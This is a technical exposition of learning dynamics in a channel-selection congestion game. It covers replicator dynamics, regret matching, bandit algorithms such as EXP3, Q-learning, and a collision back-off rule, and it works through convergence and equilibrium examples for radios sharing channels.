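The channels in the channel-selection game are exactly alike, however, so the game is not a random draw and we have to check it separately. If two agents both randomise and both sometimes use channel 1, the equilibrium is not weakly stable, because if one of them used channel 1 for certain, the other would lose c there and do better with some other action it was using. An agent can therefore randomise in a weakly stable equilibrium only by hopping between channels that nobody else uses.

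In the running example, this would mean that one agent picks channel 1 or channel 2 by a coin toss while the other three stay quiet, so one channel is always idle. Whether this is an equilibrium depends on c. A quiet agent that entered one of the channels would collide half the time and expect a payoff of (1 − c)/2. If c is below 1, it would gain by entering, so the arrangement is not an equilibrium, and every weakly stable equilibrium is pure and efficient. At c = 1, it would expect 0, so the arrangement is an equilibrium, but only if the split is exactly even. At c = 3, the arrangement is an equilibrium whenever the hopping agent uses each channel at least a quarter of the time. If the other three agents already transmit rarely, the replicator equation can lead to such an equilibrium, and throughput stays at 50%.

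The problem disappears if the two channels differ even slightly in value. If channel 2 were worth 1.01, the hopping agent would gradually settle on it, and channel 1 would become free for someone else. This is why the theorem about random costs excludes exact ties. Large collision penalties, which strongly discourage agents from entering occupied channels, can also keep them out of a channel that is free half the time.

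*Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (2007) shows a similar pattern in the minority game. Under the replicator equation, the game's equilibria with two or more randomising agents are unstable, while the set of equilibria with at most one is stable. The equilibria in that set all maximise the potential, even those with one randomising agent. In the channel-selection game, by contrast, the hopping agent leaves the potential at 1 instead of 2.

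Panageas and Piliouras prove that, in congestion games whose costs are linear in the number of users, the starting points from which the replicator equation leads to an unstable equilibrium have measure zero, so a randomly picked starting point has probability 0 of being one of them. The two-radio game belongs to this class, and its starting points that lead to an unstable equilibrium are those with x = y. With more agents the game isn't linear, because a third user on a channel doesn't make a collision any worse.

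They also use this result to compute how well learners do on average over random starting points. In one case, N agents choose among N machines, and each agent's cost is the number of agents on its machine. In the worst equilibrium, the agents choose at random, and the busiest machine has on the order of log N/log log N users. But from almost every starting point, the replicator equation leads to one agent per machine.

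### Large steps, cycles and chaos

The replicator equation describes very small steps, but real learners take finite ones. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that even when all agents move at once, the linear update improves the expected potential in every round in which anything changes. This holds for any fixed step size ε that keeps 1 − ε·cost positive. If the update's fixed points are isolated, play converges to a Nash equilibrium from any start that gives every action positive probability.

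Their proof relies on an inequality that Baum and Eagon published in the 1960s. It applies to any polynomial in the agents' probabilities with no negative coefficients. Multiplying each probability by the polynomial's derivative with respect to it, then rescaling so that each agent's probabilities again add up to 1, increases the polynomial's value unless the probabilities stay the same. Palaiopanos and colleagues build a polynomial that equals a constant minus the expected potential (measured in costs, so lower is better). Its derivative with respect to the probability of an action is 1/ε minus the cost of that action, so multiplying by this derivative and rescaling is the same as the linear update.

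Learners can still converge to the mixed Nash equilibrium. In the same work's example with two channels, two identical agents do so when they start alike and use the linear update.

The exponential version of the rule multiplies each probability by (1 − ε)^cost instead of 1 − ε·cost. The two versions are nearly the same when the step size ε is small but behave very differently when it is large. In *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) study a large family of rules that includes the exponential version. They prove that sufficiently small steps never worsen the potential under these rules, even when everyone updates at once.

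In the example by Palaiopanos and colleagues, two agents choose between two channels, each agent's loss is half the number of users on its channel, and ε = 1 − e^(−10). Each unit of loss therefore divides an action's weight by e^10, or about 22,000. If both agents start with the same probabilities, then from almost every such start they end up in a two-round cycle, in which each uses channel 1 with probability 0.145 in one round and 0.855 in the next. They cycle because the steps are so large that both agents overshoot together.

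The same numbers apply to two radios on one channel with c = 1 if each unit of payoff multiplies an action's weight by e^5. Both radios transmit with probability 0.145 in one round and 0.855 in the next. A message gets through in 25% of rounds, half as often as in the mixed equilibrium, and each radio loses about 0.25 per round on average.

Play can also be chaotic when the channels are unequal. Palaiopanos and colleagues make one channel 1.4 times as costly as the other, set ε = 1 − e^(−40) and again start both agents alike. They find an orbit that repeats every three rounds. By a theorem of Li and Yorke, a one-dimensional system with such an orbit also has orbits of every other length, and an uncountable set of starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and drift apart.

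These examples need both agents to start exactly alike. Under the exponential rule with a shared step size, each agent's odds of using channel 1 shrink more when the other uses it more, so any gap between their odds widens in every round. In the radio example, agents with starting probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 separate within about five rounds and go on to a pure equilibrium. For two agents, then, the cycles are more a failure to break symmetry than a failure to learn. They matter more in models where one set of probabilities describes a whole population, as in the games that Falniowski and Mertikopoulos study. In those games, the linear rule converges at any step size, while the exponential rule becomes unstable once the steps are large enough, and in nearly all cases chaotic.

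### What low regret guarantees

Much of the theory of learning in games asks for less than convergence of play. It asks only that an agent has little regret. An agent's regret after T rounds is the total payoff it would have received from the best single action, used in every round, minus the total it did receive:

R(T) = max over actions a of Σ [u_t(a) − u_t(played)].

An agent has no regret if R(T)/T goes to zero or below. Multiplicative weights achieves this against any sequence of opponents' actions if the step size shrinks suitably over time, but this guarantee fails with a large fixed step. The two radios in the cycle each lose about 0.25 per round and would have lost nothing by staying quiet, so their regret grows without limit.

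If all agents have no regret in the ordinary sense, called external regret, the joint frequencies of their actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no agent would gain by ignoring its instructions and using one fixed action in every round. A correlated equilibrium is stricter, because no agent would gain even by changing its action after seeing its instruction. Agents need low internal regret to reach the set of correlated equilibria. Internal regret compares what an agent earned with what it would have earned by using some action b every time it used action a.

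In the running example, suppose that a device draws one of the 12 pure equilibria at random in 60% of rounds and signals all four agents to stay quiet in the other 40%. An agent that obeys expects 0.3 per round. It would expect 0.1 if it always used the same channel and 0 if it always stayed quiet, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because an agent told to stay quiet can infer that both channels are free with probability 4/7 and would gain by transmitting. Throughput is 60%, but agents that check only their external regret have no reason to change their behavior.

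With two radios and one channel, the two concepts coincide. At c = 1, low regret then guarantees that a message gets through at least half the time on average. This rules out the lockstep pattern, but low regret still allows independent coin tosses, turn-taking and one radio holding the channel forever, since none of these leaves either radio with positive regret.

Outcomes can be much worse in other games. Kleinberg and colleagues note that load-balancing games have correlated equilibria that are exponentially worse than any mixed Nash equilibrium. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos cite Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's result that agents can have negative regret at all times while playing only actions that some other action always beats. Monnot and Piliouras, in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*, establish a strong equivalence between no-regret play and coarse correlated equilibria,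 so sharper predictions must rely on the particular learning rule or game.

### Regret-based learners on the channels

Cigler and Faltings tested two such rules in the channel-selection game. One is regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell published in 2000. An agent that used action a in the last round calculates, for every other action b, how much more it would have earned on average had it used b whenever it used a. It switches to b with a probability proportional to this amount, or zero if the amount is negative, and otherwise repeats a. Hart and Mas-Colell assume that every agent can observe everyone's actions, and they prove only that the joint frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria.

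The other rule comes from Blum and Mansour (2007), who showed how to turn any learner with low external regret into one with low internal regret. An agent runs several copies of the learner and combines their recommendations into one set of probabilities. After each round, it updates each copy in proportion to its weight in the combination. Cigler and Faltings used this method with polynomial weights, a learner that lowers the weight of each action in proportion to its loss, much like the linear update.

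Each rule ran 128 times per setting. Every run ended in a pure equilibrium, so all the channels were in use and only C of the agents ever had access. Both rules took longer to settle than the rule Cigler and Faltings designed for this game.

The theorems for these rules are equally consistent with turn-taking or a fair lottery. Pure equilibria have the advantage of being strict, so once play reaches one, every further round adds to the evidence against leaving it. The experiments don't prove that play always settles on a pure equilibrium, but their results agree with the saddle calculation for a different rule.

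Researchers asked two decades ago whether regret matching reaches Nash equilibria in potential games, but until recently nobody had proved that it does. In *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) study a simpler form of the rule, in which an agent adds up the external regret of each action and plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. They compare it with regret matching+, a variant that resets negative totals to zero after every round and has been used with great success in poker programs.

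The reset lets an agent adapt much faster when circumstances change. Suppose an agent in the running example has been quiet for 1,000 rounds while others held both channels. Under plain regret matching, its total for each channel is then about −1,000. If the holder of channel 1 leaves, that channel's total rises by 1 per round, so the agent waits about 1,000 rounds before trying it. Under regret matching+, the total was at zero when the holder left, so the agent may transmit in the next round. Multiplicative weights is about as slow as plain regret matching. With ε = 0.1, the agent would need about 1,100 rounds to restore its odds of transmitting to their level before the quiet period.

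Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues use this weakness to build two-player games with identical payoffs for both players in which plain regret matching is extremely slow. The players move through a sequence of joint choices, each better than the last. Each new choice would have done badly at all the earlier stages, so its total regret is very negative by the time it becomes worth taking, and each wait is longer than the one before. With m actions per player, the whole sequence takes at least on the order of m^(αm) rounds for some constant α > 0. The joint frequencies of play approach a coarse correlated equilibrium exponentially faster than the players' strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. Whether plain regret matching always reaches a Nash equilibrium eventually remained open. In their 2026 paper, Anagnostides and colleagues prove a similar exponential bound for multiplicative weights.

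No path of profitable moves in the channel-selection game has more than N + C − 2 steps, so the game cannot contain a long staircase. We can therefore learn little from these bounds about how long its learners take, although the bounds show that a potential alone does not make learning fast.

Regret matching+ has a stronger guarantee. When agents update one after another, each update raises the agent's payoff against the others' current strategies, and so raises the potential. The increase is at least the square of what the agent could still gain by switching, divided by its accumulated regret. Regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so these increases cannot shrink fast enough to continue forever unless the agents are close to equilibrium. This gives a bound of order 1/δ⁴ on the number of rounds until no agent can gain more than δ by switching. If all agents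 update at once, the bound is weaker, of order 1/δ⁸, and applies to a version in which agents stop updating when they have less than δ to gain.

The 2025 paper left open whether regret could grow that fast in a potential game. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Self-Bounding Regret Matching+ in Potential Games and Product-Simplex Optimization*, proved that it cannot when agents update in turn. An agent with m actions that starts with zero regret never has more regret than √(m − 1) times the difference between the highest and lowest values of the potential. In the running example, the potential ranges from −2 to 2 and each agent has three actions, so no agent's total regret ever exceeds 4√2, or about 5.7, however long the agents play. The result also improves the bound on the number of rounds to order 1/δ² for agents that skip updates when they have little to gain.

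These theorems guarantee a Nash equilibrium, but not a particular kind. One result for simultaneous updates, by Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, requires every agent in a symmetric game to start with the same strategy, so that their strategies stay identical throughout. In the channel-selection game, such agents could reach only a symmetric equilibrium, and with c = 1 all four would then have an expected payoff of zero.

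## Learners that see only their own payoff

Multiplicative weights and regret matching both use the payoffs of actions an agent did not take. Under bandit feedback, the agent must estimate these payoffs from its own experience. For a large family of learning rules, the noise in these estimates does not change which equilibria attract the agents, but they must choose their step sizes more carefully.

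### Estimating the payoff of an untried action

The usual method is importance weighting. An agent that chose an action with probability p and received payoff u records u/p for that action and 0 for all the others. Averaged over the agent's own random choice, the estimate for an action is

p·(u/p) + (1 − p)·0 = u,

which is what the action would have paid in that round. The method works even for actions the agent rarely takes, because each of the few trials counts for more.

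Single estimates can still be far off. The average squared estimate is u²/p, which grows without limit as p shrinks. An agent that tries channel 1 with probability 1/100 and gets a message through records an estimated payoff of 100. To limit this, agents explore by picking an action uniformly at random with probability ε, so with K actions no action's probability falls below ε/K.

EXP3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", combines the two ideas. An agent keeps a weight w for each of its K actions and chooses action a with probability

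p_a = (1 − γ)·w_a/Σw + γ/K.

If the learner then receives reward r, it multiplies w_a by exp(γr/(K·p_a)) and leaves the other weights unchanged. The parameter γ is both the exploration rate and the step size.

The standard version needs rewards between 0 and 1, so in the running example with c = 1, let a success count as 1, silence as 1/2 and a collision as 0. Take γ = 0.1 and an agent whose three actions have equal weights, so that it chooses each with probability 1/3. Suppose it transmits on channel 1 and succeeds. The weight of channel 1 grows by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.105, and its probability in the next round is

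0.9 × 1.105/3.105 + 0.1/3 ≈ 0.354,

while channel 2 and silence each fall to 0.323. Had the agent stayed quiet, the weight of silence would have grown by a factor of 1.051. After a collision, no weight changes at all. With rewards on this scale, an agent leaves a busy channel only because the weights of its other actions grow.

Constant exploration lowers payoffs even after the agents have settled on who uses which channel. Suppose they have reached one of the 12 pure equilibria, but each agent still picks a random action 10% of the time. Throughput is about 85%. The two holders each earn about 0.72 per round instead of 1, and the two left-out agents each lose about 0.06 per round because most of their random actions end in collisions. Agents therefore do better if they explore less over time.

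### Only strict equilibria attract

Exponential weights belongs to a family of rules known as "follow the regularised leader". An agent keeps a score y for each action and in round n adds the step size γₙ times that action's estimated payoff. It then plays the mixed strategy x that maximises

Σ y_a·x_a − h(x),

where h is a convex penalty that discourages the agent from committing too early. Without the penalty, the agent would always play the action with the highest score. If h is Σ x log x, the result is exponential weights. If h is half the sum of the squared probabilities, the agent can drop an action's probability all the way to zero.

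*Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) proves that in generic games, which have no accidental payoff ties, an equilibrium is stable and attracting for such learners if and only if it is strict. Stable and attracting means that, for any probability below 1, play that starts close enough to the equilibrium stays close and converges to it with at least that probability. The result holds under both full information and bandit feedback, so giving agents less information does not reduce the set of stable and attracting equilibria.

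With bandit feedback, the step size γₙ and the exploration rate εₙ must be small enough and satisfy three conditions:

- Σ γₙ = ∞, so that the agents never stop learning before they arrive.
- Σ γₙεₙ < ∞, which limits the total error from exploration. The other agents explore too, so an agent's estimates describe payoffs against their experiments as well as against the strategies they are learning.
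- Σ γₙ²/εₙ < ∞, which limits the total noise, since rarely tried actions have very noisy estimates.

If γₙ shrinks like 1/n^p, with p at most 1, and εₙ like 1/n^q, the last two conditions require p + q > 1 and 2p − q > 1. For example, p = 0.7 and q = 0.35 satisfy both. With εₙ = n^(−0.35), agents explore about 9% of the time after a thousand rounds and 0.8% after a million. Basic EXP3 does not meet the conditions. It sets γₙ = εₙ, so the third condition becomes Σ γₙ < ∞, which contradicts the first.

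Near a strict equilibrium, each agent's equilibrium action has a higher payoff than any alternative by some margin, so each update moves play closer on average. To prove that such equilibria attract, Giannou and colleagues measure the distance from equilibrium with a function that is zero only at the equilibrium. After n rounds, this distance is at most its starting value plus the accumulated pull towards equilibrium, which is negative, and the accumulated errors from noise, exploration and finite step sizes. Doob's maximal inequality bounds the highest level the accumulated noise ever reaches, so with high probability the errors stay small forever and play stays near the equilibrium. If it stayed there without converging, the pull would add up to minus infinity and the distance would become negative, which is impossible.

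Mixed equilibria do not attract play because they are not stable. Stability would require play that starts near the equilibrium to stay, with high probability, within any given distance of it, however small. But the estimated payoffs of two actions that an agent uses sometimes differ, and the update then changes the agent's probabilities by an amount proportional to the step size. If the given distance is smaller than this change, a single such round takes play outside it.

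At the symmetric mixed equilibrium of the running example, an agent uses each channel with probability 0.206. When it transmits, it records 4.85 or −4.85 for the channel it used and 0 for silence. The scores stay the same only if all four agents are silent, which happens in about 12% of rounds.

This argument shows only that play cannot remain within about one step of a mixed equilibrium. The saddle calculation for the two radios adds that small differences between the agents then grow. In *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) had already shown that mixed equilibria do not attract agents with full information who adjust continuously and without noise. They track the agents' scores instead of their probabilities, and show that any set of starting points changes shape but keeps its volume as the scores evolve. If an equilibrium in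 which every agent uses all its actions attracted everything nearby, a region would have to shrink to a point, which constant volume rules out. At the two radios' saddle, the rates of shrinking and growth are likewise equal. Flokas and colleagues extended the result to all equilibria that are not strict. Their volume argument does not carry over to noisy updates in separate rounds, because play can jump.

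### What this means for the channels

With c above 0, all 12 pure equilibria of the running example are strict, so each attracts play that starts nearby. The symmetric mixed equilibrium, which gives all four agents the same expected payoff, does not attract nearby play. These learners can therefore settle reliably on a pure equilibrium, which leaves two agents without access, but not on the symmetric one.

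The smaller c is, the closer play has to be to the equilibrium for a left-out agent to do better by staying quiet. Staying quiet is better only if the channel is busy more than 1/(1 + c) of the time, which is more than half the time at c = 1 and more than 99% at c = 0.01. If all four agents explore 10% of the time, a left-out agent finds a given channel free in about 6% of rounds. At c = 0.01 it would then gain by transmitting, so the agents have to explore much less for play to stay at the equilibrium. At c = 0, a left-out agent never learns from its payoffs to stay off the holder's channel.

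Identical channels cause a further complication if the collision penalty is large. At c = 3, the equilibria in which one agent randomizes between the two channels while the others stay quiet form a continuous range. No single equilibrium in this range is attracting, but play can drift along the range without leaving it. The randomizing agent earns 1 on either channel, so it has no incentive to favour one. If the learning steps shrink over time, the agent's total random drift is limited, and it can settle on a mixture. The theorem does not rule this out because it applies only to single equilibria, not to connected sets of them.

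### Convergence from any starting point

The strictness theorem is local, so it does not guarantee that four agents who begin by choosing at random will come close to one of the 12 equilibria. In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled, deterministic rule that responds to current play leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if an agent's updates do not depend on the other agents' payoff functions, which is true of every independent learner. A guarantee for all starting points therefore has to use some special feature of the game, such as the potential in congestion games.

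*Learning with Bandit Feedback in Potential Games* (Héliou, Cohen and Mertikopoulos, 2017) studies exponential weights with importance-weighted estimates. If the agents keep exploring at a constant rate ε, play converges with probability 1 to an approximate equilibrium, and the approximation improves as ε gets smaller. If exploration fades at a suitable rate, play converges with probability 1 to an exact Nash equilibrium. Both results hold wherever the agents start.

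The proof shows that over many small steps the noise averages out and play follows the replicator equation. The expected potential rises until play stops changing, but play could in principle stop at a point that isn't a Nash equilibrium. For example, four agents who never transmit would stay silent under the replicator equation, because an action with probability 0 stays at 0, even though each agent could earn 1 by transmitting. A separate argument rules this out by showing that if play converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium.

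The theorem guarantees a Nash equilibrium but not necessarily a pure one, although Héliou and colleagues obtain a pure limit with probability 1 in a different setting, where agents have noisy estimates of all their payoffs and the noise pushes in every direction. The theorem also assumes a generic game, in which play can come to rest at only finitely many points. The two-radio game satisfies this assumption, but the running example does not, because an agent facing two free, identical channels can rest at any mixture of them.

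All these results use shrinking steps or constant exploration. D'Andrea, Gensbittel and Renault (2024), in *Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms*, studied constant step sizes without forced exploration, for agents who see the payoff every action would have given. They proved that the probability of playing a given strict equilibrium in the next round tends to either 0 or 1. They also proved that if the agents' strategies converge, the actions that each agent still uses must give the same payoff with certainty, not just on average. This excludes the symmetric mixed equilibrium, where transmitting gives 1 or −1 and silence gives 0, but not the hopping agent. They left the bandit case open.

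### EXP3 with varying channel quality

In practice, a radio's payoff also depends on changing signal conditions. In *Performance and Convergence of Multi-user Online Learning*, Tekin and Liu (2011) studied users whose data rate on a channel is the channel's random quality multiplied by a factor that depends on how many users share the channel. Each user doesn't know how many others there are and sees only its resulting rate, so it can't distinguish a bad channel from a crowded one.

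They showed that as γ goes to zero, EXP3 follows the replicator equation. With N channels, user i's probability p_ij of choosing channel j changes at the average rate

(1/N)·p_ij·Σ_l p_il·(ū_ij − ū_il),

where ū_ij is the expected rate user i would get on channel j. (The final formula in their lemma moves channel j's average quality outside the brackets, which is correct only if all channels have the same average quality.) An unlikely channel gets few updates, but importance weighting makes each of them larger, and the two effects cancel. This is why EXP3 has the same limit as a rule with full information, only slowed down by a factor of N.

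Tekin and Liu then apply the analysis by Kleinberg and colleagues to show that, for almost all channel qualities and interference factors, play converges to the set of pure equilibria if γ is arbitrarily small. Exactly identical channels may be among the exceptions. Users in their model also cannot stay quiet, and sharing a channel lowers the rate without making it negative. Four users on two similar channels could therefore settle two to a channel, leaving nobody out. Their theorem supports the claim that bandit learners reach pure equilibria, but the exclusion of some agents depends on collision losses that their model does not include.

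The pure equilibria in their model may be inefficient, and users need more information to do better. If users know how many there are in total and how many are on their own channel, a different randomised rule reaches the best allocation in the long run. With four users, its total loss after n rounds grows at most slightly faster than n^(7/8), so the loss per round falls to zero, but slowly.

### Learning automata

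Some older rules do without estimates altogether. A learning automaton keeps only its current probabilities and moves them towards the action it has just taken, in proportion to the reward. In the linear reward-inaction rule, an agent with probabilities q that takes action s and receives reward r between 0 and 1 updates each probability by

q_a ← q_a + b·r·(1 − q_a) if a = s, and q_a ← q_a − b·r·q_a otherwise,

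where b is a small step size. With b = 0.1 and three equally likely actions, a successful transmission on channel 1 raises that channel's probability from 0.333 to 0.4. A collision, with reward 0, changes nothing.

On average, action a's probability changes by b·q_a times the difference between its expected reward and the agent's average reward, so this rule also follows the replicator equation when steps are small. In *Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms*, Bournez and Cohen (2009) analysed a family of such rules in which one randomly chosen agent updates per round. They proved that in potential games the expected potential improves on average in every round, up to small perturbations, and used this to bound the time agents take to get near an equilibrium.

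Without forced exploration, however, these rules can get stuck. An agent that puts all its probability on one action never tries another, so once every agent has done this, their joint choice stays fixed, whether or not it is an equilibrium. Bournez and Cohen point out that an earlier convergence theorem for a similar rule is incorrect for this reason.

For example, two radios can both learn to stay quiet. Suppose each starts by transmitting half the time, with the same rewards as before. Each round in which a radio stays quiet brings it a reward of 1/2 and multiplies its probability of transmitting by 1 − b/2. This probability can fall so fast that neither radio ever transmits. If both update every round, the chance of this is about 0.8% with b = 0.5 and less than one in ten billion with b = 0.1. Small steps make this particular failure very unlikely but do not rule it out. In Bournez and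 Cohen's remedy, the agent sometimes shifts a little probability towards a random action, whatever its reward, so play always leaves such points eventually.

### Independent Q-learning

Q-learning is among the most widely used methods in reinforcement learning. In a game without changing states, it reduces to keeping a running estimate Q(a) of what each action pays. After taking action a and receiving payoff u, the agent sets

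Q(a) ← Q(a) + α·(u − Q(a)),

where α is the learning rate. It then mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate. In the ε-greedy version, it picks a random action with probability ε. In the softmax version, it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how much it experiments.

The standard proof that Q-learning converges for a single agent assumes that the agent's surroundings follow fixed rules, which is not true when other agents are learning too. David Leslie and E. J. Collins proved in 2005 that a softmax version of Q-learning with rescaled updates converges in two-player games that are zero-sum or give both players the same payoffs. The limit only approximates a Nash equilibrium because the agents keep experimenting. Gürdal Arslan and Serdar Yüksel proved in 2017 that agents reach a pure equilibrium in a wide class of games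 if they hold their strategies fixed during long phases of learning and only occasionally switch to a better one. Neither proof covers agents who all run ordinary ε-greedy Q-learning and adjust after every round.

The temperature makes a big difference to the two radios. Exponential weights adds payoffs up, so even a small advantage eventually dominates. Q-learning averages them, so the estimates stay between −1 and 1 at c = 1, and a softmax agent with a fixed temperature never fully commits. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the two radios' estimates for transmitting. If both transmit about half the time, a small gap between Q₁ and Q₂ changes, on average, at a rate proportional to

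1/(2τ) − 1.

The gap grows if the temperature τ is below 1/2 and shrinks if it is above 1/2. At τ = 0.2, one radio ends up transmitting about 99% of the time and the other less than 1%. At τ = 0.6, both keep transmitting half the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0. A fixed temperature can therefore keep the radios at an equal but wasteful outcome that they would move away from under exponential weights.

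### How long convergence takes

Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos (2016), in *Exponentially Fast Convergence to (Strict) Equilibrium via Hedging*, showed that if agents know the exact average payoff of each action, exponential weights with a constant step size γ approaches a nearby strict equilibrium exponentially fast, with the distance shrinking as e^(−aγt) after t rounds. Here a is the smallest loss any agent would suffer by deviating. In the channel-selection game, a is the smaller of 1 and c, so learning is slow when the collision penalty c is very small. If agents observe all payoffs with noise, they need shrinking steps, but the distance still falls almost exponentially with high probability.

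Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Taming the Exponential Action Set*, obtained a similar local rate under semi-bandit feedback, where an agent learns the payoff of each resource it used and no others. In the channel-selection game, each agent uses only one resource at a time, so semi-bandit and bandit feedback are the same.

Bounds that hold from any starting point are much weaker. They concern the gap, which is the most that any agent could gain in a given round by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues (2023), in *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games*, gave a rule based on gradient descent, for which the average gap over T rounds is at most δ in expectation once T is of order

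n^6.5·m^7/δ^5,

where n is the number of agents and m the number of resources. To get this bound, the agents must know n and m. The rule also gives each agent low regret, whatever the others do. For comparison, Panageas and colleagues cite a bound of n^12·m^9/δ^6 for an earlier method by Qiwen Cui and colleagues (2022), which has no such regret guarantee.

With four agents, three resources (two channels and silence) and δ = 0.1, the formula by Panageas and colleagues gives about 2 × 10^12 rounds, and the earlier one about 3 × 10^17, before multiplying by unspecified constants. The formulas show that the time grows polynomially, but they don't predict how long real agents would take. In simulations of traffic networks by Panageas and colleagues, the gap fell faster than the theory guarantees. Leello Dadi and colleagues extended the approach in 2024 to agents who learn only the total cost of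 all the resources they used, which makes no difference when each agent uses just one.

Dong and colleagues describe the result by Cui and colleagues as convergence of the strategies averaged over time, whereas Panageas and colleagues describe it as a bound on the average gap, like their own. A bound on the average gap is the stronger guarantee. For example, the averaged strategies of the two radios that move in lockstep have no gap, but in every round each radio could gain 1 by doing the opposite.

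Play can have a small average gap without settling on a pure equilibrium, because the gap is also zero at the symmetric mixed equilibrium. With a tolerance of 0.1, the four agents in the running example satisfy the bound if each uses each channel with any probability between 0.17 and 0.26, and throughput is then only about 40%. Ruling this out also requires an argument that play leaves mixed equilibria, which the strictness theorem does not provide for this rule. In the version for agents who do not know n and m, step sizes shrink like t^(−3/5) and no resource's probability falls below t^(−1/5), which violates the theorem's limits on both exploration error and noise. After a million rounds, agents in this version still take each unwanted action at least 6% of the time, which limits throughput to about 74% even around a pure equilibrium.

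In 2023, Panageas and colleagues knew of no convergence rate for the agents' actual strategies in congestion games, as opposed to an average over rounds, unless play started close to an equilibrium. The 2026 method by Michou and colleagues is designed to make the actual strategies converge under semi-bandit feedback, but to the symmetric mixed equilibrium rather than a pure one.

A bound on the average gap also doesn't determine which agents get access. The average gap can be equally small whether the same two agents hold the channels forever or all four take turns, because play that moves between pure equilibria has a gap only during the moves.

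## A rule built for the game: back off after a collision, keep what works

With a rule written for this game alone, four agents sharing two channels settle on a pure equilibrium after about three rounds on average. For the same case, the bound that Panageas and colleagues proved for bandit learners is about 2 × 10^12 rounds, but their method has to work in every congestion game. The specialized rule doesn't require estimates of each action's payoff, and an agent that has a channel to itself never experiments again.

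### The back-off rule

Cigler and Faltings (2011), in *Reaching Correlated Equilibria Through Multi-agent Learning*, introduced the rule for agents that all observe a common random signal. Without the signal, each agent does the following:

1. Pick a channel at random and transmit on it.
2. After a success, keep the channel.
3. After a collision, go quiet with probability p. Otherwise, try the same channel again.
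4. While quiet, listen to one randomly chosen channel per round. If it was free, transmit on it from the next round on. If it was busy, stay quiet.

An agent observes the outcome of its own transmissions and the state of the one channel it listens to. Beyond that, it needs to know only which channels exist and when each round starts. It doesn't need to know how many other agents there are or what they earn. The rule doesn't use the collision cost c, so the agents settle in the same way when c = 0, whereas agents that learn only from payoffs would then have no reason to stay off a busy channel.

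### One channel as a Markov chain

With a single channel, only the number of transmitting agents matters for how play continues. This number forms a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. From i transmitters, the chain moves as follows:

- If i is 2 or more, each transmitter persists with probability 1 − p, so j of them remain with probability (i choose j)·(1 − p)^j·p^(i−j). The quiet agents hear a busy channel and stay out.
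- If i is 1, the lone agent succeeds and keeps the channel. State 1 is absorbing, meaning that the chain never leaves it.
- If i is 0, all N agents hear a free channel and transmit in the next round, so the chain restarts from N.

Cigler and Faltings use two lemmas to bound the time to reach state 1. The first bounds how long a contest takes to go from N transmitters to one or none. Each collision leaves a fraction 1 − p of the transmitters on average, so their number shrinks geometrically. The expected duration is less than log N/log(1/(1 − p)), rounded up, plus 1/p. This bound is of order (log N)/p.

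The second lemma puts the probability that a contest ends with one transmitter instead of none above 1 − p. Cigler and Faltings prove it by induction, but there is a shorter way. Look at the last round of the contest, in which i ≥ 2 transmitters become one or none. One remains with probability i(1 − p)p^(i−1), and none with probability p^i. Given that the contest ends in this round, the probability of a single survivor is therefore

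i(1 − p) / [i(1 − p) + p].

This is lowest at i = 2, where it equals 2(1 − p)/(2 − p), which is still more than 1 − p.

A contest that leaves nobody on the channel starts again from N, so the agents need fewer than 1/(1 − p) contests on average. Multiplying this by the length of a contest gives an expected time of

O(log N / (p(1 − p))).

The number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the number of agents, so the rule is fast even when many agents compete. With 64 agents and p = 1/2, a contest takes fewer than 8 rounds on average and produces a holder at least two-thirds of the time. Including the silent rounds between contests, the channel has a permanent holder after fewer than 12.5 rounds on average.

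### Two radios, and the choice of p

Let two agents collide on one channel, with p = 1/2. With probability 1/2 exactly one of them gives up, and the other holds the channel from then on. With probability 1/4 both persist and collide again. With probability 1/4 both give up, which costs a silent round before they collide again. The expected time T from a collision to a settled allocation therefore satisfies

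T = 1 + T/4 + (1 + T)/4,

so T = 2.5 steps. On average, the channel has two collisions and half a silent round before the first message gets through.

When p is low, collisions last longer because both agents tend to persist. When p is high, they tend to back off together and then return together. For two agents the expected time is (1 + p²)/(2p(1 − p)), which is 5.6 at p = 0.1 and 10.1 at p = 0.9. It is lowest, at 2.41, when p is about 0.41. The expected number of collisions, 1/(2p(1 − p)), is lowest at p = 1/2, so that value is better if collisions do harm and silent rounds do not.

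Two identical agents running the same rule need at least 2 steps on average to take different roles. As long as they have the same history, they transmit with the same probability q, so they act alike with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 1/2. Zhang, Combes and Yang (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels*, prove a related limit for a channel where a lone message gets through with probability μ. Up to a factor of two, the lowest possible probability that two agents have failed to take different roles after n rounds is (1 − μ/2)^n. With μ = 1, this probability halves every round. Under the back-off rule with p = 1/2, it is multiplied by about 0.64 per round in the long run. The back-off rule is slower because both agents always transmit after a silent round. If each transmitted with probability 1/2 instead, the average would fall from 2.5 steps to the minimum of 2.

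### Several channels

For C channels, Cigler and Faltings prove an expected time of

O( C/(1 − p) · [(log N)/p + C] ).

The (log N)/p term is again the length of a contest. The added C is the average number of rounds a quiet agent takes to find a given abandoned channel when it listens to one random channel per round. Each channel may need about 1/(1 − p) contests. The factor C in front covers the worst case, in which the channels settle one after another.

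Ignoring constants, the formula gives about 19 rounds for the running example with p = 1/2. Solving the Markov chain exactly gives 2.8 rounds from a random start and 4.0 if all four agents start on channel 1.

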